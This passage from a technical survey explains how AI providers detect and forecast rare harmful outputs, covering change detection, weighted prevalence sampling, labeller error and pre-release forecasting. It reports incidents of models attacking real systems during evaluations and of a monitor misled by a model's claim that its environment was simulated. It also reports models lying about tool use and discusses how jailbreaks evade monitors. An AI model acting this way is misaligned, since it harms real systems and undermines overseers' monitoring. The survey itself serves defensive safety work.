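All of this requires the sum to tend downward in normal traffic and upward during an attack. In the example, ℓ averages −0.95 before the attack and +1.08 during it, and would average zero at 12.3 requests an hour. An attack that adds only two requests an hour leaves the sum tending downward, so the monitor will probably miss it for a long time. A harmless rise to 13 requests an hour will eventually set it off. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the classical problem takes both distributions as given. A provider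 facing a new jailbreak knows only the normal one and has to guess the other.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran their own CUSUM monitor over the messages within individual conversations. The upward tendency did not appear, and the monitor had a recall of 12.11% and a false positive rate of 15.1%.

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one. A betting test can limit the chance of ever raising one. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that scores will differ from the average for harmless traffic. If traffic is harmless, no bet has an expected profit, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, so the provider can raise an alarm when it does.

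The limit on false alarms holds only if the test uses the true average score of harmless traffic. In Leong's simulations with a 5% limit, the false alarm rate stayed below 1% when the test used the true average, but reached 4.5% in the worst case when it used an estimate from 500 scores. Harmless traffic also changes over the years, so the limit stops holding even if the provider's original estimate was accurate.

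### Can a rare attack move a traffic-wide statistic?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two sets of scores in the share falling below any given level, so changing a share c of requests can raise it by at most c. For two sets of 100 harmless scores, the statistic exceeds 0.19 by chance about 5% of the time, which is why Leong's monitor needed contamination of around 20%. In the same simulation, CUSUM detected contamination of 4% after about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, because one run gave 100% and another 6.6%.

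Even 4% is thousands of times the prevalence in the example service. Suppose a new jailbreak accounts for 10 requests an hour out of about 417,000, or 1 in 42,000, and half of them score above the level in the CUSUM example. To detect it, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would need roughly 3 billion scores, or most of a year's traffic, even with a perfectly known reference. CUSUM on the hourly count above the level would take about six hours. CUSUM is faster mainly because it uses only the count in the tail, where harmless counts vary much less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic treats a gap of a given size the same everywhere, while higher criticism accounts for this difference in variation.

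*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) points out that CUSUM's delay is inversely related to the distance between normal and attack traffic. A rarer attack is closer to normal traffic and takes longer to notice. The table uses the h/D approximation with one false alarm a month, and assumes that the provider tuned the monitor to the right size of attack:

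| Extra requests an hour above the level | Average delay | Extra requests by the time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 17 |
| 5 | 6 hours | 30 |
| 2 | 35 hours | 70 |
| 1 | 6 days | 140 |

A patient attacker therefore gets more requests through before the alarm goes off than a hasty one. These delays are also underestimates, because the provider first has to remove daily patterns from the hourly counts.

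So a rare attack can noticeably change the number of requests in the tail of the harm scores while barely changing the overall distribution, if the classifier gives at least some of the attack's requests high scores.

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, found a change in online comments that a toxicity classifier's scores did not reveal. They used seven monitors to compare comments from 2017 with earlier ones. Attacks on people's identity had become more common by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points. Yet the statistic for the text as a whole reached only 0.08, well below the alarm level of 0.30, and the classifier's average score fell slightly.

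None of the four monitors that used only the text or the classifier's output raised an alarm, although the researchers chose the alarm levels by hand, and a lower one might have caught the change in the text. The three monitors that did raise an alarm relied on people's labels of the comments. A provider has such labels only for the few requests its reviewers read.

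## Measuring how often violations occur, and what finding none proves

The monitors that detected the change in DriftGuard's comments depended on human labels, and a provider can afford to label only a little of its traffic. It can sample more heavily from requests that a classifier rates as likely violations, then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates how often violations occur. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this every day for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing service.

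### Favouring suspicious posts without biasing the estimate

The system measures the share of a day's views that went to violating posts:

θ = Σⱼ CⱼYⱼ / Σⱼ Cⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of times people saw post j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post violates a policy and 0 if it doesn't. An exact answer would require labels for tens of millions of posts a day. The system labels a sample instead, and gives each post a weight that determines how likely it is to enter the sample:

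wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε).

Here sⱼ is the post's harm score and ε is a small positive constant. The chance pⱼ that a single draw picks post j is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If two posts have the same number of views but harm scores of 0.5 and 0.005, the system is up to 100 times as likely to draw the first.

After labelling the sample, the system estimates prevalence as

θ̂ = Σᵢ (CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σᵢ (Cᵢ/pᵢ),

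where both sums run over the sampled posts. Dividing by pᵢ is called inverse-probability weighting, and it cancels the favouritism. Suppose a violating post had 200 views and a 1 in 50,000 chance of selection in each draw. When a draw picks it, it adds 200 × 50,000 = 10 million to the top sum. The other 49,999 times out of 50,000 it adds nothing, so it adds 200 per draw on average, which is its true number of views. The same is true of every post, whatever its score.

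Each sum is therefore unbiased. Their ratio has a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows. A provider that knows the total number of views from its logs can avoid this bias by dividing by that total instead.

The argument fails for any post that has no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a post that never enters the sample. The formula therefore includes ε, which gives even a post with a score of zero some chance of selection. Posts that the classifier has not scored yet get a typical score, such as the day's median.

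The system can draw its sample in one pass, like the sketches described earlier. For each post, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. This method never picks the same post twice, so the formula needs slightly different probabilities. A provider with 50 servers could have each one keep its own m posts, then combine the lists and keep the m posts with the smallest results overall.

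### What the weighting gains

In three policy areas at Pinterest, samples weighted by harm score and views contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show the effect on precision. With 10,000 labels, adding the scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Matching that precision without the scores would take more than three times as many labels.

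Favouring high scores too strongly widens the interval. Squaring the score in the weight narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Almost all the labels then went to the highest-scoring posts, so a violating post with a low score would rarely appear in the sample but would count heavily in the estimate when it did.

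The estimate does not depend on the classifier being accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less informative, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval widened by 27% and then 63%. A provider can therefore retrain its classifier without causing a false jump in measured prevalence, whereas the number of flags changes whenever the classifier or its threshold does.

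The system also stores how each sampled post's views were divided among countries and parts of the site, so it can use the same labels to estimate prevalence in any of them. An AI provider could do this for products or customers, though a small customer might have few or no labelled requests.

With 10,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a 5% change in prevalence from one week to the next in one policy area. In two others, it detects a 6% change with 50,000 labels and a 6.5% change with 100,000. Detecting changes this small requires several hundred violating posts in each day's sample, so these violations must be far more common than the example service's rate of 1 in 100,000.

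### Ten million requests, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose the example service can label 10,000 requests a day, and its classifier places 90 of the day's 100 harmful requests among the 10,000 highest-scoring. The provider labels a random 1,000 of those 10,000 requests and a random 9,000 of the other 9,990,000.

The first group contains about 9 harmful requests. Each represents 10, so the estimate for the tail is 90. The second group will probably contain none, because only 10 harmful requests remain among nearly 10 million. By the rule of three, even if none of the 9,000 sampled requests are harmful, up to 3/9,000 of the requests outside the tail could be, or about 3,300.

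The provider therefore has a fairly good estimate of the harm its classifier can recognise, and almost no information about harm that scores low. The estimate is unbiased because it averages 100, the true count, over all days, but hardly any single day's estimate is 100. On about 99% of days, the second group contributes nothing and the estimate is around 90, which is 10 too low. On the remaining 1%, the provider finds a harmful request in the second group, which counts as 1,110 and raises the estimate to about 1,200.

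The usual confidence interval does not reveal this problem, because it is calculated from the variation among the sampled requests. On a day with no harmful requests in the second group, the calculated standard error is about 28. The true standard error, which allows for the rare days with an estimate of 1,200, is about 109. A provider should therefore report the limit on low-scoring harm separately.

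The choice of how to divide the labels matters too:

| Labels in the top 10,000 | Labels in the rest | Harmful requests found, on average | Standard error of the total | Harmful requests the rest could still hold if none are found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | 0.1 | about 316 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 109 | 3,300 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 | 142 | 6,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 81 | 316 | 30,000 |
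| 10,000 | 0 | 90 | 0, but always 10 too low | No limit |

The first row divides the labels as a random sample would. Moving 990 labels to the highest-scoring requests cuts the standard error to about a third, which a random sample would need about eight times as many labels to match. Moving many more labels there finds more harmful requests but makes the estimate of their total less certain. Splits near the bottom of the table therefore suit a team collecting examples to train its classifier, while the second row is better for estimating prevalence.

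The second row is also good enough to track changes in high-scoring harm. By the formula Dobi and colleagues use, the provider could detect a rise of about 50% from one week to the next. A new jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless would not affect that measure.

### Combining strata with weights

The worked example uses stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. Pinterest's weighting is a form of importance sampling, which samples informative items more often and then corrects for the resulting bias. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two to estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes. The same mathematics applies to estimating how often requests are harmful.

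Their method gives each stratum a number of labels in proportion to its size, then favours suspicious items within it. The estimate is

Σⱼ gⱼ × (average of z·p/q over the sampled items in stratum j),

where gⱼ is the stratum's share of all items and z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For each item, p is its chance of selection if every item in the stratum were equally likely, and q is the chance it actually had. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item that could be an error has some chance of selection.

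Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon compared the methods on six datasets by relative efficiency. A value of 2 means simple random sampling would need twice as many labels for the same accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the combined method had a relative efficiency of 9.0 with 100 labels. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, a poorly chosen weighting made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), and adding strata raised its relative efficiency to 1.65. On credit data, relative efficiency was 1.11 with strata alone, 1.02 with weights alone, and 1.42 with both.

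The combined method does not always perform better: on a smaller set of digits, it reached only 2.2, while importance sampling alone reached 3.4. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro attribute such losses to two opposing effects. Separate strata remove the chance variation in how many labels each receives, but fixing the labels in proportion to stratum size prevents the method from moving them to the strata where errors are concentrated.

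That second effect would be severe at the example service if the provider defined the strata by harm score. The 10,000 highest-scoring requests are 0.1% of the traffic, so their proportional share would be 10 of the 10,000 labels, as in the first row of the table. The provider would do better to divide the traffic by product or language, for example, and use the scores to choose requests within each stratum. It could also abandon proportional shares, as the worked example does.

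All six datasets are much easier than the example service. Even the rarest errors were 0.44% of cases, 440 times the example's prevalence, so the reported gains are only a rough guide to what a provider could expect.

### When labelling errors outnumber violations

The estimates so far assume that every label is correct. Pinterest gets most of its labels from a language model, which takes a post and a description of the policy and returns a label with a short reason. The model costs about 95% less than human reviewers and can label over a million posts a day. At that speed, a provider could easily label 300,000 low-scoring requests. If it found none harmful, the limit in the worked example would fall from 3,300 to about 100.

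But a language model makes mistakes. If the labeller has recall r and a false positive rate f, the measured prevalence is

θ_measured = rθ + f(1 − θ).

A labeller that misses 10% of violations makes prevalence look only 10% lower, but even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, the measured prevalence is 90% too high.

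The effect is far larger at the example service. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller wrongly marks about one of the 1,000 high-scoring requests as harmful and nine of the 9,000 others. Each of those nine stands for 1,110 requests, so together they add about 10,000 to an estimate that should be 100. Labelling more requests does not help, because a sample of 300,000 low-scoring requests would contain about 300 false positives and, on most days, no harmful requests.

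A standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, reverses the formula:

θ = (θ_measured − f) / (r − f).

As with flag counts, a small error in f can ruin the corrected estimate. If experts check the labeller on 10,000 harmless requests and find 10 errors, chance alone makes f uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points. That makes the estimate uncertain by about 3,000 requests a day, so it may be negative.

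Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, f would have to be below one in a million to skip the correction, and showing this would take about 3 million harmless requests, all labelled correctly. Pinterest's labeller is about as good as its human reviewers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) within about 0.5% of theirs. That is reassuring for common violations, but it falls far short of showing that f is below one in a million.

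The provider can instead have people check every request that the model labels harmful, which in the worked example would be only about 19 a day. Dobi and colleagues use a limited version of this when measured prevalence rises suddenly. They run the labeller again on the same posts and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. They find that false positives are mostly borderline posts, and experts may disagree about those too.

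Experts also have to check a sample of the posts labelled harmless, because rereading the positives does not reveal violations the labeller missed. Dobi and colleagues draw this sample with the same weights as the main one, because labelling errors may be more common among high-scoring or widely seen posts, and a conveniently chosen test set would give the wrong average.

### 133 million exchanges without filters

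After a safeguard fails, a provider can scan all the stored traffic instead of a sample to check whether anyone exploited the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers. The raw transcripts survived, and any later search would have been impossible without them.

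Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had written, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

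Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

Because the scan covered all the traffic, there is no sampling error. What matters is the scan's recall. If Sonnet 5 catches a share r of misuse and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of n misuse transcripts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the largest number that could plausibly have escaped:

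| Recall of the scan | Misuse transcripts that could all have escaped |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

If a careful review of 300,000 randomly chosen exchanges had found none harmful, that result would still have been consistent with about 1,300 harmful ones among the 133 million. Scanning every exchange therefore gives much stronger evidence, even with modest recall. The article gives no recall figure for the scan, but the number of flags suggests a strict standard. Sonnet 5 flagged about 9 transcripts per million exchanges. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in production would have produced about 66,000 flags. Having fewer flags makes it possible to read the suspicious cases properly, but the stricter standard probably lowers recall.

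The independence assumption can also overstate the scan's chance of detecting violations. A contractor who knew how to disguise one request would probably disguise them all, so the scan might miss a hundred as easily as one. The table is most reliable for people who asked openly because they did not expect anyone to check.

Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found nothing concerning, so up to about 34 of the 378, or 9%, could still be real misuse. An attacker would also have been hardest to spot in this group. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026. That person could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job, and their transcripts would have looked like everyone else's. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been little work compared with the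 scan, although it would not necessarily have revealed anyone's intentions.

Anthropic's conclusion also rests partly on most of the conversations being short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that short conversations offer much protection, since someone with only one problem left to solve might need only one answer.

The review suggests that contractors did not make widespread, open attempts to get help with biological weapons. Such attempts would almost certainly have added flagged transcripts to the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming exercises, and staff read all 62. The review cannot rule out a few careful attempts, and it provides no evidence about gaps that Anthropic has not discovered. Anthropic said that discovering this gap made it more likely that other, similar problems exist. It also revised its February assessment of the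 risk from its models, which had not considered these platforms, from "very low" to "low".

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this gap from an outside tip.

### The transcripts that nobody scanned

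A scan can also miss cases outside the set it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems. The evaluations were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left some connected. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30.

In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked which models and period the search had covered and whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later explained that it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and they had overlooked the set containing this incident, in which the model also had internet access.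 Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

No calculation on the 141,000 transcripts could have revealed this. The rule of three, the recall table and inverse-probability weighting only describe the traffic the provider samples from, and the overlooked transcripts had no chance of being selected, like a Pinterest post with a weight of zero.

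Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subsidiary agents and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

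Finding known cases again is a useful check on recall, but four cases are not many. A scan with a recall of only 47% would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it ran the scan, so it may have been better at finding similar cases than unfamiliar ones. If recall for other incidents was 50%, the earlier table applies, and the scan could have missed up to four more.

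All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. This clustering is also a reason to be careful with sampling formulas. A hundred thousand clean transcripts from other sources would be little evidence about that partner's evaluations. A provider that suspected a configuration error would learn more by scanning all the transcripts from each partner separately.

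The reviewing model can also make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. If many transcripts contain the same persuasive error, a monitor may miss them all, and the recall table does not account for this case.

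Routine monitoring can have the same kind of blind spots as the July search. According to thezvi, Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude covers some traffic completely, 25% of certain potentially consequential actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and, less consistently, 0.02% of everything. Inverse-probability weighting suits this design, and an incident found through the 0.02% sample would count as about 5,000. But the monitoring excludes some kinds of use, and thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems.

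Like Pinterest's ε, such a rule would ensure that the estimate covers all the traffic. It would rarely catch anything by itself. The four incidents took place in seven evaluation runs, and a random 0.02% of transcripts would have about a 0.14% chance of including at least one of those runs.

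## Forecasting rare behaviour at the scale of deployment

Sampling and scanning measure harm after it has happened. Before releasing a new model, a provider also wants to know how often it will give harmful answers, but the provider's tests are far smaller than the traffic the model will receive. A failure that affects 1 request in 100,000 would rarely show up in a test of 1,000 requests, but it would happen about 100 times a day at the example service.

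In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare failures from small tests. They measure how likely each test query was to get a harmful answer, not only whether it got one.

### Why the most dangerous query matters most

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. If 3 of 10,000 answers to a query contain such instructions, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.0003. A test that sampled only one answer would almost certainly miss the behaviour.

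Most of the risk often comes from the tail of elicitation probabilities, meaning the few queries most likely to elicit a harmful answer. Suppose 99,999 of 100,000 queries have an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the last has a probability of 1 in 20. That one query accounts for 99.8% of the expected harmful answers. A test of 1,000 queries would probably miss it, while a day's traffic at the example service would contain about 100 like it. An attacker who finds such a query can also resend it, with a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

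Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

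### A line through the ten highest scores

To forecast the worst query in a large batch, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

This is the exponential tail (ξ = 0) of the generalised Pareto fit, applied to ψ. They use ordinary least squares to fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is then (log n + b)/|a|, which can be converted back into a probability.

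The method is easier to follow in powers of ten. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Expected worst query |
|---|---|---|
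| 100 (observed) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.79 | 1 in 6 |

No test query in this example had more than a tiny chance of success, but the forecast for one day of the service's traffic includes a query that succeeds one time in six.

Ten scores are few for such a long extrapolation. Even with an efficient estimator, the slope would be uncertain by about a third, so the factor of 1.5 could easily be 1.3 or 1.7. The forecast for ten million queries would then be 1 in 25 or 1 in 3. Extreme value theory also allows tails of other shapes, and Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with the regular decline in a language model's errors during training.

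### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemical topics and 9 biological ones, and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To save computation, they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, or of the key word within it, instead of sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting aggregate risk.

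The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table converts the average errors into factors, so a tenfold error means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 50-fold | about 240-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
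| Aggregate risk | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

A 50-fold error is less serious than it sounds when the probabilities are tiny, and the average absolute errors in worst-query risk were all below 0.02. Of the forecasts that were off by 50-fold on average, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

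A model could give the same information in many ways, so one fixed sentence represents them poorly. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. In some cases, no test query produced the key word more than half the time, but a query in the larger batch did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of these cases.

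The method also worked for behaviour that no user had requested. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of developer instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do in real use.

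All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool. Real attackers change their queries when they fail, and a new jailbreak can be far more effective than anything in the test. The tested range is also small compared with deployment, where the example service receives 500,000 requests in 72 minutes. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

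### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simpler method called Deployment Simulation, which begins with real conversations and needs no extrapolation:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
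3. Use a language model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
4. Take the share of bad replies as the forecast, then repeat the measurement on real traffic after the release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 7. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

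Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the accuracy varied:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

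The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

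Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violence, changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, the source of OpenAI's headline figure of 92%. The company's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right about all four large changes. When small changes are counted too, each method was right about seven of GPT-5.4's nine categories.

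For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the results.

A model could behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and it is less likely to think so in real conversations than in traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all samples from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

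Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the provider wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

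### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection Anthropic used for its thresholds. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they also correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would behave better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

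*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, so the dataset contains little agentic work. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for ordinary chat traffic but a poor one for agent traffic.

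### How rare is too rare to count

Counting works only for behaviour that appears in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Forecasts become unreliable well before a behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000, for example, would mean only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

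Serious misuse can be much rarer. In the example service, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. If a new model complied with 1 in 1,000 of those, it would give one harmful answer per 100 million requests, or one every ten days. A simulation of a million requests would include about ten harmful ones and have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in weighted prevalence sampling, but they have not yet tested this.

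### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Another option is to make the harmful answers themselves more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how often ordinary tests miss these answers. They put 313 plainly harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

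Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They then sample k answers from this version and estimate the original model's elicitation probability as

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model considers answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the chance that the original model would write that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the chance that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000. The weights remove the bias, just as Pinterest's weights correct for drawing more suspicious posts.

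With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

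The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the original model. If it writes harmful answers that the original almost never would, and rarely writes the ones that the original might write, a few heavily weighted answers dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the original model write everything after the first few words.

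Small changes in wording had large effects. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimate for Phi-4, another of the models, from about 1 in a million to 19%. A provider therefore learns little from one version of a question. To forecast the risk for n new queries, Angell and colleagues use

P(at least one query above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

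where F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, which they estimate from the test. The forecasts were accurate when they used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the other 70%. That was a fairly easy test, since the split was random and most questions probably appeared on both sides in different words.

Importance sampling gives a better estimate of each test query's elicitation probability because it covers harmful answers in any wording, and the straight-line forecast extends those probabilities to larger numbers of queries. However, the unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use the method only on open models. The experiments also left out reasoning models and long conversations.

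### Multiplying larger probabilities

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare events without access to a model's internals. Their method, RARETRAP, uses subset simulation, a technique from engineering that expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. To estimate how often a model gives extremely long answers, it works as follows:

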